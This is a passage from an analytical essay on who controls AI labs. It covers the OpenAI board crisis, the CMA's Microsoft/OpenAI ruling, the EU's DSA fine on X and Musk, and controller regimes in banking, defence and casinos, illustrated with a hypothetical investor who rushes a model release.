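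Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to let a largely self-appointing board protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licence. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value. Unilever then gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, against the board's wishes.

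Fried and Reiter find the same pattern in Altman's dismissal, which was apparently motivated partly by safety concerns and nearly destroyed OpenAI's value. After he returned, several researchers known for their concern about safety left to start competing companies, and Fried and Reiter think OpenAI may have become less safe as a result.

Two cases are not much evidence, and the directors may have had other reasons for dismissing Altman. The OpenAI case also supports a different conclusion. Its directors answered to no investor and had full legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, but they still lost to the staff and Microsoft. More legal duties would not have changed the result unless somebody had also restrained the people putting pressure on the directors.

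Fried and Reiter think Anthropic's arrangement is better for investors because stockholders can remove the trustees, which should discourage extreme decisions. They expect stockholders to leave the trustees alone if humanity is really at risk. That is plausible when the danger is obvious, but stockholders and trustees are most likely to disagree when the evidence is incomplete, as it was when Dana wanted to release a model before its biological tests were finished.

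If Dana's lab had a trust like Anthropic's, the trustees could replace the directors who went along with her. Unlike OpenAI's committee, they could not veto the release. Under Anthropic's charter before the share sale, the trust was entitled only to five days' notice of certain major transactions, and launching a model is not obviously one of them. To stop the release, the trustees would have to learn of Dana's instruction, remove the directors and appoint others willing to overrule management before the model came out.

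## Have regulators found that outsiders control an AI company?

Two regulators have demanded internal documents and published their conclusions about who controls a company. Regulators can do this without suing first, whereas a shareholder who suspects that an outsider is running a lab usually has to sue before seeing the lab's emails. In March 2025 Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), decided that Microsoft had a great deal of influence over OpenAI but did not control it. In December 2025 the European Commission decided that Elon Musk controlled the social network X and its holding company, which also owned his AI lab, xAI.

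The CMA was examining whether Microsoft's power could harm competition, and the Commission was enforcing rules for online platforms. Neither was investigating the safety of a model, but both had to decide who really ran a company.

### Five days in November 2023

At the start of November 2023, the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had six directors. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, ran the company, while Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo were independent. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman as directors. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the dismissal less than an hour before the public did.

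On the evening of 19 November, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new research lab. The next day, most of OpenAI's staff signed a petition threatening to join him there unless the board reinstated him and resigned. The following morning, Microsoft confirmed that it would hire any of them who wanted to join. That evening, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers.

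The CMA began looking into the partnership on 8 December 2023 because it thought Microsoft might have gained control of OpenAI. According to the timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), it formally launched its inquiry on 4 March 2025, after 15 months of preliminary work, and announced its decision the next day.

### Three levels of control

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) sets out the three levels of control in British merger law. *Material influence* is the ability to affect a company's policy, for instance by vetoing proposals. *De facto control* is the ability to determine that policy without a majority of votes. *Legal control* means a controlling interest, usually a majority of the votes. The CMA can review a deal when a firm first reaches any of these levels, and again if it later moves to a higher one.

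There is no sharp line between material influence and de facto control. The CMA considers votes, board seats, loans and supply contracts, and gives more weight to how the relationship works in practice than to its legal form. For AI labs, it asks whether the lab depends so heavily on a partner that the partner can influence or control its commercial policy. This test is much broader than Delaware's new definition of a controlling stockholder, which leaves out computing contracts.

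Microsoft accepted that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019. But the CMA has only four months to act after a merger takes place or its main facts come out, and it had let that deadline pass. In 2019 it saw no reason to investigate because OpenAI was not yet selling anything in Britain. It considered the partnership again in early 2023, when Microsoft sent it a note about a new $10 billion investment, and concluded that Microsoft's influence had not changed. By the end of 2023, the CMA could review the partnership only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

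Microsoft denied that it had. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft did not even have material influence. In September 2024 it changed its account, describing how Microsoft could put pressure on it through five inputs critical to OpenAI's business and giving examples of when Microsoft had done so. The CMA redacted the list of inputs. OpenAI had a reason to stress this pressure because it was seeking better terms from Microsoft around that time, but internal documents from both companies supported the view that the pressure was real.

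### Money

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI before it added an undisclosed sum in October 2024, but it received few formal powers in return. Its vetoes covered matters that financial investors usually want protected. The 2019 and 2021 agreements allowed it to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements dropped the right. After Altman returned, Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings, which it gave up in July 2024.

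The internal documents suggested that Microsoft had more power over OpenAI than its contracts gave it. Microsoft's executives were in regular contact with OpenAI's managers, and the CMA found instances in which Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy. The CMA cited an August 2023 strategy paper by Microsoft's senior managers but blacked out the paper's proposals.

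By the time of the decision, OpenAI depended less on Microsoft's money. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from investors, including the venture firm Thrive Capital, the Japanese group SoftBank and the chipmaker Nvidia, and arranged a credit line of more than $4 billion with banks. The board of its nonprofit had also grown from four members to ten, and Altman was the only executive on it.

The CMA called Microsoft an influential actor in the events of November 2023 rather than the driver of them. The board had dismissed Altman for reasons unconnected with Microsoft, which had hardly any direct contact with the directors afterwards. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's offer to hire him and his colleagues. But the petition came from OpenAI's own staff and executives, who could have made the company worthless by leaving. Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave credible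 but would have meant little without it.

### Computing power

Computing power was Microsoft's strongest source of influence over OpenAI. For years OpenAI had to buy all of its computing power from Microsoft, both to train its models and to run its products. The CMA found that controlling this supply let Microsoft put significant pressure on OpenAI. That control had limited OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other firms' cloud services.

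On 21 January 2025, six weeks before the decision, Microsoft announced looser terms for OpenAI. OpenAI could now buy new computing capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it, and could build more of its own with other partners, mainly for research and training. The same day, OpenAI announced Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Emirati investment firm MGX to build data centres for OpenAI. Its planned initial spending was $100 billion.

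OpenAI's new freedom to use other suppliers of computing power counted against de facto control, because that test requires the power to determine policy. A lab's only possible supplier can threaten to withhold something the lab cannot replace, but a lab with alternatives can refuse the supplier's demands and survive, though it may have to pay more. Microsoft kept its right of first refusal and remained the only supplier for OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. The CMA therefore thought Microsoft could still use computing power to exert a high degree of influence, but not enough to amount to control.

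### Intellectual property

Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property. The main exceptions were that OpenAI could still use it and kept anything related to artificial general intelligence for itself. The two companies shared revenue from commercial uses, and the contracts restricted how each could sell the technology.

The CMA described several proposed deals between OpenAI and other companies. In the first half of 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about collaborating with a firm whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the firm seems to have built its own product using OpenAI's API. Apple also approached OpenAI that year about putting ChatGPT into its devices, and Microsoft appears to have been content with that deal.

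Other evidence suggested that OpenAI was independent. It developed its own models, and in August 2023 it launched a version of ChatGPT for businesses that was aimed at Microsoft's customers. In 2024 it connected ChatGPT to Google's file-storage service as well as Microsoft's. A company that Microsoft controlled would have been unlikely to do all this.

### What the CMA decided

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but could not determine its commercial policy. Because Microsoft's influence had not risen to that level of control, the CMA had no jurisdiction and did not decide whether the partnership harmed competition. It warned that its decision did not mean there were no competition concerns.

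The decision describes Microsoft's power in March 2025. It does not clearly settle whether Microsoft had controlled OpenAI earlier, for example in the summer of 2023, when OpenAI had no other source of computing power and a much smaller board. If a regulator looks only at current control, an informal controller can avoid a finding of control by loosening its contracts during the investigation. There is no evidence that Microsoft did so for that reason, and OpenAI's need for more computing power is enough to explain the new terms.

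The test also concerns commercial policy, meaning how a company behaves in the market, its strategic direction and its commercial goals. A release date would normally count, because it affects what the company sells and when. Decisions about how long to test a model for biological risks, or whom to tell about a security breach, might not count. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products, but in its published decision the CMA did not examine whether this was true of safety work.

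The CMA has found more outside influence over OpenAI than over any other lab. In November 2024 it decided that Google had not acquired even material influence over Anthropic, although Google had invested billions of dollars in the company and supplied it with computing power.

### The board texts

More evidence about Microsoft's role came out in 2026 at the trial of *Musk v. Altman*. GeekWire published details from a text thread of 21 November 2023 between Altman and Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott. Altman was negotiating his return to OpenAI and wanted their views on who should join its board.

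Scott answered "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, as a candidate. Nadella pointed out that another candidate, Bing Gordon, had connections to Amazon. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. Neither joined the board. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella suggested, joined later.

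But the executives did not get everything they wanted. When Altman proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, Smith objected that Summers was too "mercurial" and therefore too risky. Altman asked whether they could accept the proposal, Nadella asked to call Summers that night, and Summers got the seat.

Musk's lawyers argued that the thread showed how much influence Microsoft had over the board without a formal governance role. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Both accounts are consistent with the CMA's earlier finding that Altman consulted Microsoft about the new board and that Microsoft's part was not decisive. Microsoft could make some candidates much less likely to be appointed, but it could not choose the board.

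The text thread matters more for safety than for merger law, because an investor with no vote on a release can affect it years later by helping to choose the directors who oversee releases. GeekWire reports that Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested for the board had a background in safety. Nadella replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem and had wanted a board mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up". None of the texts is an instruction about a model, so they would give little support to a shadow-director claim.

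### Why the Commission named Elon Musk

On 5 December 2025, the European Commission imposed the first fines under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that sets duties for online platforms. The fines totalled €120 million: €45 million for misleading users about which accounts X had verified, €35 million for an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and €40 million for obstructing researchers who wanted access to public data.

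The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) has four addressees. The first is the Irish company that operates X in the EU, and the second is X Holdings, which owned it through a chain of subsidiaries. The third is X.AI Holdings, which became the parent of both X and xAI in March 2025. The fourth is Musk, as the person who ultimately controlled the group. The Commission had earlier proposed treating all of Musk's main private companies, including SpaceX, the tunnelling firm The Boring Company and the brain-implant maker Neuralink, as one "Musk Group", but it left those three out of the final list of addressees.

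The DSA puts its duties on the "provider" of a service without defining the word. The European Commission reasoned that the duties would achieve little if they covered only a local subsidiary that carried out decisions made elsewhere, because someone higher up would have to decide to comply. It therefore read "provider" to mean a *single economic unit*, a group that acts as one in the market because its members do not decide their conduct independently. Such a unit can include a controlling shareholder as well as companies.

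The Commission borrowed the idea of *decisive influence* from EU competition law to work out who belonged to the unit. A parent has decisive influence over a subsidiary that follows its instructions in all material respects instead of deciding its own conduct. If the parent owns all the shares, regulators may presume that it uses this influence unless the parent proves otherwise. That presumption linked the three companies, because the first owned all of the second and the second owned all of the third.

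It did not cover Musk, who had outside shareholders. The European Commission relied on what X had said about his stake and on the company's articles of association, and blacked out the details of both. The Commission added that he had bought Twitter, as X was then called, through companies he owned. It also used his posts from November 2022, when he announced the changes to the verification checkmarks, and February 2023, when he defended charging for data access that researchers used to get free. The Commission was now imposing fines for both practices, among others.

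X objected that the Commission had designated only the Irish company when it first brought the platform under the act's strictest rules. The Commission answered that it designates services, not companies, and that it had no power at that stage to demand information about a group's ownership. X also said that its Irish company would have exclusive authority over the service in the EU, but this did not persuade the Commission, which looked at who made the strategic decisions.

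X had a better argument about the word "provider". Competition law calls an economic unit an "undertaking". The DSA uses that concept to define the turnover used to cap fines, but not to define who must obey the act. X could argue that the legislators knew how to include the whole economic unit and chose to do so only for calculating the cap. The European Commission replied that the word "undertaking" belongs to competition law, and that the DSA's purpose requires a broad reading of "provider" anyway.

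EU competition law provides precedents for applying rules to a company's owners as well as the company. In 1984 the EU's highest court treated an Italian businessman and the firms he controlled as a single undertaking. In 2021 it upheld a decision that made Goldman Sachs jointly liable for a €37.3 million cartel fine on Prysmian, a cable maker that the bank's investment funds had controlled. Goldman had not taken part in the cartel, and its liability covered a period when the funds owned less than half of Prysmian.

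Musk held office as well as shares, so he is not a clear example of an informal controller. The Commission cited an American court order recording that he had been chairman and sole director of X's holding company when it took over Twitter. But its reasoning about decisive influence did not depend on those positions, so it could also apply to an owner who held no office. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) concludes that enforcing the act has become a matter of corporate governance as well as platform governance.

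### Did the Commission fine Musk personally?

Musk complained that the Commission had fined him personally. Three days after the decision, the Commission said he was wrong, according to *X will have to pay fine, EU Commission says after Musk criticism* (Brandstätter, 2025). Few people could check at the time, because the decision was still confidential. A US House committee released a copy in January 2026, and the Commission published its own in May, according to *X's EU digital services law fine decision published* (MLex, 2026).

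The text supports Musk more than the Commission's statement did. Article 4 imposes each of the three fines on the Irish company "jointly and severally with" X Holdings, X.AI Holdings and Musk, so the Commission can collect the whole amount from any of the four. If X pays, Musk owes nothing, but if none of the companies pays, the Commission can pursue him for all €120 million. The Commission's statement may have meant only that there was no separate fine for Musk and that the Commission expected X to pay.

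Including Musk could also have raised the fine. The maximum for each infringement is 6% of the provider's worldwide turnover. In September 2024, a Commission spokesman said that an individual could count as the person with decisive influence. Fortune (2024) reported that counting all of Musk's companies could increase the maximum about thirty-fold, from roughly $200 million.

Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) noted that the fine was lower than expected and did not rely on the revenues of Musk's other businesses. The Commission had asked for the turnover of the whole unit that Musk controlled, but X supplied figures only for X Holdings. Each fine was below 6% of X Holdings' turnover alone, so the Commission did not need the larger figure.

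### The challenges in Luxembourg

*X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court* (Brandstätter and Crofts, 2026) reports that the General Court, the EU court that hears challenges to Commission decisions, registered three cases on 16 February 2026. The Irish company and X Holdings brought one (T-114/26), X.AI Holdings brought another (T-120/26), and Musk brought the third (T-121/26). In a statement quoted in The Record's *Musk and X launch legal appeal against EU’s record €120 million fine*, X called the investigation superficial and alleged serious procedural errors.

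X.AI Holdings makes eight arguments, which EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) lists. The first three are about control:

- The Commission never addressed a designation decision to X.AI Holdings, and EU decisions bind only the parties to whom they are addressed.
- A "provider" does not include everyone connected to the service through shares or other links.
- The single economic unit is an exception to the principle that people answer only for their own conduct, so the Commission cannot use it under the DSA without authority from the legislature. The Commission also failed to prove that Musk and the three companies formed such a unit, and nobody had misused the corporate form.

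Fourth, X.AI Holdings argues that it had no fair chance to defend itself. In its next three arguments, it disputes the Commission's interpretation of the rules on deceptive design, advertising archives and researchers' access. In the last, it challenges how the Commission calculated the fine and complains that the Commission punished it for a period before it existed.

That complaint looks strong because X.AI Holdings became X's parent only in March 2025, after the infringements began in August 2023 and the Commission sent its preliminary findings in July 2024. The company could win on this point without overturning the finding that owners can be providers. Musk is also asking the court to annul the decision in his own case, but he could not easily use the same argument because he had controlled X since October 2022.

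On 24 September 2026 the US government applied to intervene in support of Musk and of the case brought by the Irish company and X Holdings. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) objects to the Commission's reading of "provider" and defends the general principle that authorities may not disregard a company's separate legal identity to act against its shareholders. It also objects that the Commission brought in unrelated American companies that Musk owns. This objection is stronger against the Commission's method for calculating the maximum fine than against the final list of addressees, which leaves out SpaceX, The Boring Company and Neuralink.

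The Commission said the next day that it was ready to defend the decision (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). All three cases were then pending. They are the first challenges to a fine under the DSA, and the ruling could also influence how courts read the word "provider" in the EU AI Act.

### A statute that names controllers

A legislature can avoid most of this dispute by stating in law that controllers are liable. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, which deals with illegal and harmful online content, does so in Schedule 15. Where a company provides a regulated service, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can give certain enforcement notices jointly to the company and to an individual who controls it. Both are then liable for what the notice requires, including any penalty. Ofcom still has to prove control, but it does not have to persuade a court that "provider"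 includes an owner.

### Dana's influence

Dana would very probably have material influence over her lab under British merger law. In 2007 the competition authorities found that the broadcaster BSkyB could materially influence its rival ITV with 17.9% of the shares, largely because it could probably block resolutions that needed a 75% vote. Dana's stake is larger, and the Competition and Markets Authority would also count her computing contract.

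De facto control is less certain. Dana has a record of deciding when models come out, which the CMA did not find in Microsoft's case. But the CMA would also look for times when the lab had acted against her wishes, such as by making a deal with one of her competitors, and would ask how quickly the lab could replace her computers. If she decided only the release dates while management set prices, chose customers and raised money, the CMA might well find only material influence.

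By then it might be too late to act on that finding. If Dana had bought her stake openly two years earlier, the four months for reviewing it would have passed, and the CMA would have to prove that she had since moved up to de facto control, as it tried to do with Microsoft. Even if it succeeded, it would be reviewing the effect on competition. It could order her to sell her shares if that effect was harmful, but it could not hold her responsible for skipping the biological tests.

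The European test would be harder to meet. No presumption would apply at 20%, so the Commission would have to prove that the lab followed Dana's instructions in all material respects. Showing that the lab obeyed her for two years, but only on releases, would probably not be enough. Her position as a supplier would also count for less than it does in British merger law, because a customer that relies on a supplier usually remains a separate business. Decisive influence normally depends on economic, organisational and legal links that make two businesses one unit.

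But if the Commission did prove decisive influence, then under the approach in the X decision she would be jointly liable for the whole fine, and her computing firm's revenue could count towards the maximum. The Commission would not have to show that she had ordered the particular breach, or even known about it. She would be liable only if the lab had broken a rule that the Commission enforces, and the DSA has no rule requiring a lab to finish its biological tests before it releases a model.

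Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom would need to show that Dana controlled the lab, and her 20% would not prove that by itself. If Ofcom showed that she did, it might make her share a penalty for illegal content on the lab's service. The act would not ordinarily cover the release that hurt people, because the failure was in the testing of the model.

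## Which regulated industries vet people who influence a firm from outside?

The CMA and the European Commission examined Microsoft and Musk after each had gained influence over a company. In finance, defence contracting and casinos, regulators try to identify influential outsiders earlier, and some outsiders need permission to buy a stake. Regulators can insist on this because the firms themselves need official approval to do business.

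### British banks and insurers

Anyone who wants to become a *controller* of a British financial firm must first notify a regulator in writing. Under *Control Over Authorised Persons* (2023), part of the Financial Services and Markets Act, a person acquires control by holding 10% of the shares or votes in the firm or its parent. A smaller holding also counts if it gives the person significant influence over the firm's management. One firm can have several controllers.

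The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, handles these applications for banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) handles most others. They consider the buyer's reputation and experience, among other things. The assessment can take up to 60 working days, not counting pauses to ask for more information, according to the FCA's *Change in control*. Acquiring control without approval is a crime. The regulator can also suspend the voting rights and ask a court to order the sale of the shares.

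If Dana's lab were a bank, she would have needed approval to reach 10% and again to reach 20%. But an outsider whose power comes only from a contract does not need approval, even if it supplies computers the bank could not operate without. The law firm Proskauer notes that a person must own at least some shares or votes to be a controller through significant influence.

Britain introduced the Senior Managers Regime for banks in 2016, after the financial crisis. It focuses on who makes decisions rather than who owns shares. A firm needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior role such as chief executive or head of risk, and it must write down what that person is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in that person's area, the regulator can fine or ban the person for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

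One of these roles, SMF7, is for people who work outside the firm. It originally covered employees and officers of the firm's parent or another company in its group who had significant influence over part of the firm's regulated business. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) extended it in April 2026 to controllers and representatives who look after their interests. The FCA did not make the same change for firms that it alone regulates.

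Firms initially identify their own SMF7s, but the PRA can also name one, and the firm must then apply for that person's approval. Five respondents to the PRA's consultation objected to this power, mostly because they thought it would make Britain less competitive. The PRA replied that it expected to use the power only in exceptional circumstances.

According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the extension to controllers applies only to those with a continued and sustained involvement in the firm's day-to-day management or conduct of business. The PRA also narrowed its guidance on group executives after firms complained that it would catch people who merely set strategy for a whole group. The guidance now focuses on those responsible for carrying out the strategy, or who could otherwise affect the safety and soundness of the British business. A parent company's chief executive who told a subsidiary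 to grow faster but left the details to its managers could argue that he was not an SMF7.

Dana would find that harder to argue, because she spent two years deciding when products came out. The firm would have to seek approval for her as an SMF7, and the PRA could then fine her personally if she caused the firm to launch a product before completing the tests the PRA's rules required. The PRA could also fine her for acting without approval if she knew, or should have known, that she needed it.

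The two regulators consulted on making a specific senior manager responsible for AI, but most responses opposed the idea and the regulators did not adopt it. Noon (2026) explains in *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability* that existing managers are responsible instead, so the person in charge of retail lending also answers for the AI used there. This makes someone accountable at a bank that uses a model, but not at the lab that built it.

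### American banks

In the United States, a company controls a bank if it holds at least 25% of any class of the bank's voting shares or can choose a majority of its directors. The Federal Reserve can also find that a company that meets neither test has a *controlling influence* over the bank's management or policies. A company that controls a bank needs the Federal Reserve's approval, is supervised by it, and generally must stay out of businesses unrelated to finance. Most technology companies could not accept that last condition, so they have a strong reason to avoid controlling a bank.

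The Federal Reserve used to judge controlling influence mostly case by case. In 2020 it adopted a rule with tiers of presumption, under which an investor with more votes can have fewer other ties to the bank before the Federal Reserve presumes control. One of those ties is business between the two companies:

| Investor's share of votes | Business with the investor that triggers the presumption |
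| --- | --- |
| 5% to just under 10% | 10% of the bank's annual revenue or expenses |
| 10% to just under 15% | 5% |
| 15% to just under 25% | 2% |

An investor with at least 5% of the votes is also presumed to control the bank if it fills a quarter of the board seats or has a contract that significantly restricts the bank's discretion. The investor can try to rebut this presumption with evidence.

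If Dana's lab were a bank and she held her 20% through her computing firm, the firm would almost certainly exceed the 2% limit, because it supplies most of the lab's computing power. The Federal Reserve would then presume that the firm controlled the lab, even with no evidence that management had obeyed her. Under bank rules, Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI would count as control by itself if the shares carry votes, although the CMA found that Microsoft could not determine OpenAI's policy. Fixed limits like these are easy to apply in advance, but they also catch investors who never interfere.

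The controlling-influence test applies to companies, not individuals. A separate law requires individuals to notify a regulator before they acquire control, which usually means 10% of the votes.

Regulators can also punish individuals as *institution-affiliated parties*. The FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, defines these in its guidance *Bank Subsidiaries and Affiliates*. They include directors, officers, employees and controlling stockholders, as well as any shareholder, consultant, joint venture partner or other person who "participates in the conduct of the affairs" of the bank. Independent contractors, such as lawyers and accountants, count only if they knowingly or recklessly take part in serious misconduct.

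A regulator can remove such people from a bank and ban them from the whole industry. The ban can stop a shareholder from voting for directors. The regulator has to prove three things: misconduct, such as a breach of the law or an unsafe practice; harm to the bank or its depositors (a probable loss is enough), or a gain to the person; and either dishonesty or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. Fines require less proof, and in the worst cases can reach $1 million a day before adjustment for inflation. Anyone who defies a ban can go to prison for up to five years.

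This is the broadest definition in any of the regimes discussed here. Dana could meet it by telling management when to launch a product, even if she owned no shares and the board knew nothing about her. A narrower banking rule, eCFR's *12 CFR 215.2* (2024), similarly treats anyone who takes part in major policymaking, other than as a director, as an executive officer, with or without a title or salary. The rule limits loans to insiders, who might otherwise avoid the limits by giving up their titles.

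American regulators also have a good chance of finding out who is influencing a bank. The law reproduced in OpenJurist's *12 USC 1820* requires a full on-site examination of each insured bank at least once every 12 months, although some smaller banks can go longer. Examiners can take testimony under oath about a bank's ownership and affairs. If an examiner asked why a product was released before its tests were finished, Dana's name might come up before anyone was hurt.

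### Defence contractors

A company that wants classified work from the US Department of Defense needs a *facility clearance*, and certain *key management personnel* need personal security clearances. These always include the most senior manager, the chair of the board, and the officials in charge of security and insider threats. The board can exclude other directors and officers who lack clearances by passing a resolution stating that they will not see classified information and cannot affect the company's classified work. A parent company must either hold a clearance or accept exclusion.

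The department also checks for *foreign ownership, control or influence*. A company is considered to be under it if a foreign interest has the power to decide matters affecting the company's management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm a classified contract. The power can come from shares, a contract or any other source, and it counts even if nobody has used it. Companies therefore have to disclose foreign debts, foreign income and foreigners' rights to appoint directors, as well as foreign shareholdings of 5% or more.

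The remedy depends on how much power the foreign investor has. If the investor has a small stake and no right to a board seat, a board resolution may be enough. A majority owner may have to give most of its voting rights to American citizens with security clearances and keep a say only over a few large matters, such as selling the company. If the company does not carry out the agreed remedy or fails to report a change, the government can invalidate the company's clearance. The company then cannot win new classified contracts and may lose those it has.

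If Dana were a foreigner and the lab did classified work, the rules on foreign influence would cover her power to suspend the computing contract, even though she had never threatened to use it. If she were American, those rules would not apply to her. The rules on key management personnel probably would not either, because they cover a company's own officials.

Excluding someone from classified work protects secrets but doesn't limit their influence over a firm's other decisions. An investor barred from seeing a lab's classified work could still press the lab to release a commercial model early.

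### James Packer and Crown Resorts

Casino regulators worry that criminals will control a casino through someone respectable. The New South Wales regulator therefore vets both the licence holder and its *close associates*, the people and companies with influence over it. Crown Resorts, Australia's largest casino company, was a close associate of the subsidiary that held the licence for its new Sydney casino. Crown's history is one of the best-documented examples of a person steering a company without sitting on its board.

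James Packer was responsible for much of Crown's success and chaired it until August 2015. He left the board that December, returned in August 2017, and resigned again in March 2018 for personal reasons. His private company, Consolidated Press Holdings (CPH), remained Crown's largest shareholder, with about 46%, and had nominees on its board.

Five months after Packer's second resignation, Michael Johnston, a CPH executive and Crown director, asked Crown for what he called a minor amendment to CPH's services agreement. In a hearing transcript from the NICC (2024), now the state's casino regulator, a lawyer explains that the purpose was to let Crown keep giving Packer confidential information. At a meeting Johnston attended, a committee of Crown's board decided that a separate document would be better. Crown and CPH signed this document, the Controlling Shareholder Protocol, in October 2018.

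*The Bergin Inquiry*, part of Victoria's later Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence, describes how the protocol worked in practice. Crown's chief financial officer, Ken Barton, sent Packer financial reports almost every day. Its chairman and chief executive, John Alexander, told Packer what the directors had discussed, including in private sessions. Andrew Demetriou, supposedly an independent director, assured Packer by email that he was committed to the best interests of Crown "and, most importantly, you".

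Packer also gave instructions, telling Barton in March 2019 to make sure "for your own sake" that Crown met its plan for the next financial year. Alexander asked him to approve cuts to staff and salaries, although Packer later testified that he had only agreed to Alexander's proposal. The information also had commercial value to CPH. The New Daily's *Crown Resorts stops sharing information with James Packer* (2020) reported that Johnston had access to Crown's confidential forecasts while he worked on CPH's sale of 19.99% of Crown to a rival, Melco.

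In August 2019, that sale and press reports linking Crown to organised crime led the regulator to appoint a former judge, Patricia Bergin, to investigate. Her report, the State of NSW's *Inquiry under section 143 of the Casino Control Act 1992 (NSW)* (2021), found that the Crown subsidiary was unfit to hold the Sydney licence and that Crown was unfit to be its close associate. Crown had facilitated money laundering through two subsidiaries' bank accounts, which alone was enough to justify both findings. It had also dealt with tour operators linked to organised crime and exposed its staff in China to arrest.

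Packer's influence was therefore not the legal reason that Crown was unfit, but Bergin thought it had helped cause the failures. She concluded that he held the real power at Crown, because of his personality and because its managers were so submissive. He had "remotely" manoeuvred parts of the business, with good intentions but "rather disastrous consequences".

Crown's China business is the clearest example. Barry Felstead, who ran it, reported to Johnston and Packer, bypassing Crown's chief executive, risk committee and board. When Chinese police questioned an employee, Felstead told Johnston but not Packer, although he reported to both, and neither Felstead nor Johnston alerted the board. In October 2016, while Packer was off the board, the police arrested 19 Crown employees, 16 of whom went to prison. Similarly, if an AI lab's executives reported informally to a powerful investor, a failed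 safety test could go unreported to both the investor and the board.

### What changed at Crown

Crown ended the protocol and the services agreement in October 2020, during the inquiry. Johnston, Demetriou, Barton and two other directors resigned within a month of the report. In April 2021 CPH agreed with the regulator that it could keep its stake, by then 37%, if it did not receive confidential information from Crown or discuss the business with Crown in private. CPH also had to agree not to seek a board seat before October 2024.

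CPH itself made these promises, so they bound the outsider directly, unlike the conditions that OpenAI accepted from the attorneys general. The Australian regulator did not have to prove in court that Packer was a shadow director. CPH had good reason to cooperate because its shares would have been worth much less if the casino had no licence.

Bergin also suggested a licence condition requiring the regulator's approval for new arrangements between Crown and Packer. *Bergin Inquiry recommendations*, from the Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence, lists her broader proposals. Acquiring 10% of a casino company would require approval. The regulator could certify any person as a close associate, allowing it to vet someone who held no shares or office. A new specialist commission would regulate casinos with the powers of a standing royal commission. The state set up a commission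 in 2022, and its charter includes reviewing the suitability of casino operators and their close associates (NICC, 2025).

CPH objected to limits on shareholdings, arguing in a submission to the Victorian royal commission that its influence had come from board seats, the services agreement and shared information, not from its shares (CPH, 2021). It pointed out that Crown's three largest shareholders then held about 60% between them and none influenced the casino's management. CPH had an interest in saying this, and its large stake had helped it get those seats and agreements. But it was probably right that a cap on shares would not stop an outsider with loyal executives and daily reports from influencing a firm.

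Victoria's commission called Crown's conduct in Melbourne disgraceful. The state appointed a special manager to supervise the casino and gave Crown two years to become fit to hold its licence, according to Vixio's *'Disgraceful' Crown Melbourne Leashed After Stay Of Execution*. The state also raised the maximum penalty for breaking its casino law from A$1 million to A$100 million. Packer received more than A$3 billion for his stake when the American investment firm Blackstone bought Crown in 2022.

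### What an AI regulator would need

In the United States and Britain, a lab does not need a licence to release a general-purpose model, so an AI regulator that learned about Dana could not threaten to close the lab if she refused vetting and kept giving instructions. Governments have other leverage over some labs, such as public contracts and OpenAI's need for approval of its restructuring. But a lab can do without a public contract, and a restructuring gives officials leverage only while they are considering it.

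A licence is also not enough without inspections. Regulators in three states had vetted and licensed Crown, but newspapers exposed its worst problems before the regulators did. The protocol required Crown to consider certain conditions before it shared information with Packer, so it might have looked like a safeguard on paper. Bergin learned how Packer used his influence by reading emails and questioning witnesses. At an AI lab, an inspector would need similar access to messages between managers and investors, and the expertise to recognise that a test had ended too early.

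The regulator would also need to know whom to look for. Lists of large shareholders would reveal Dana but not a supplier that owns no shares. The American defence rules are a better model because they require companies to disclose foreign contracts and debts as well as shareholdings. An AI regulator could similarly require labs to disclose their computing contracts and conditional funding, and could confidentially read the revenue targets that Anthropic blacked out of its public filing.

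It is harder to decide what would make someone unfit to influence an AI lab. Financial regulators check a buyer's honesty and competence, and casino regulators look for links to crime. Dana might have a clean record and know a great deal about computing, so she could have passed any such check when she bought her shares, two years before the harmful release. Rules like those for SMF7s would be more useful against her because they would make her answer for what she did after the purchase.

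## When do safety laws reach whoever actually runs the operation?

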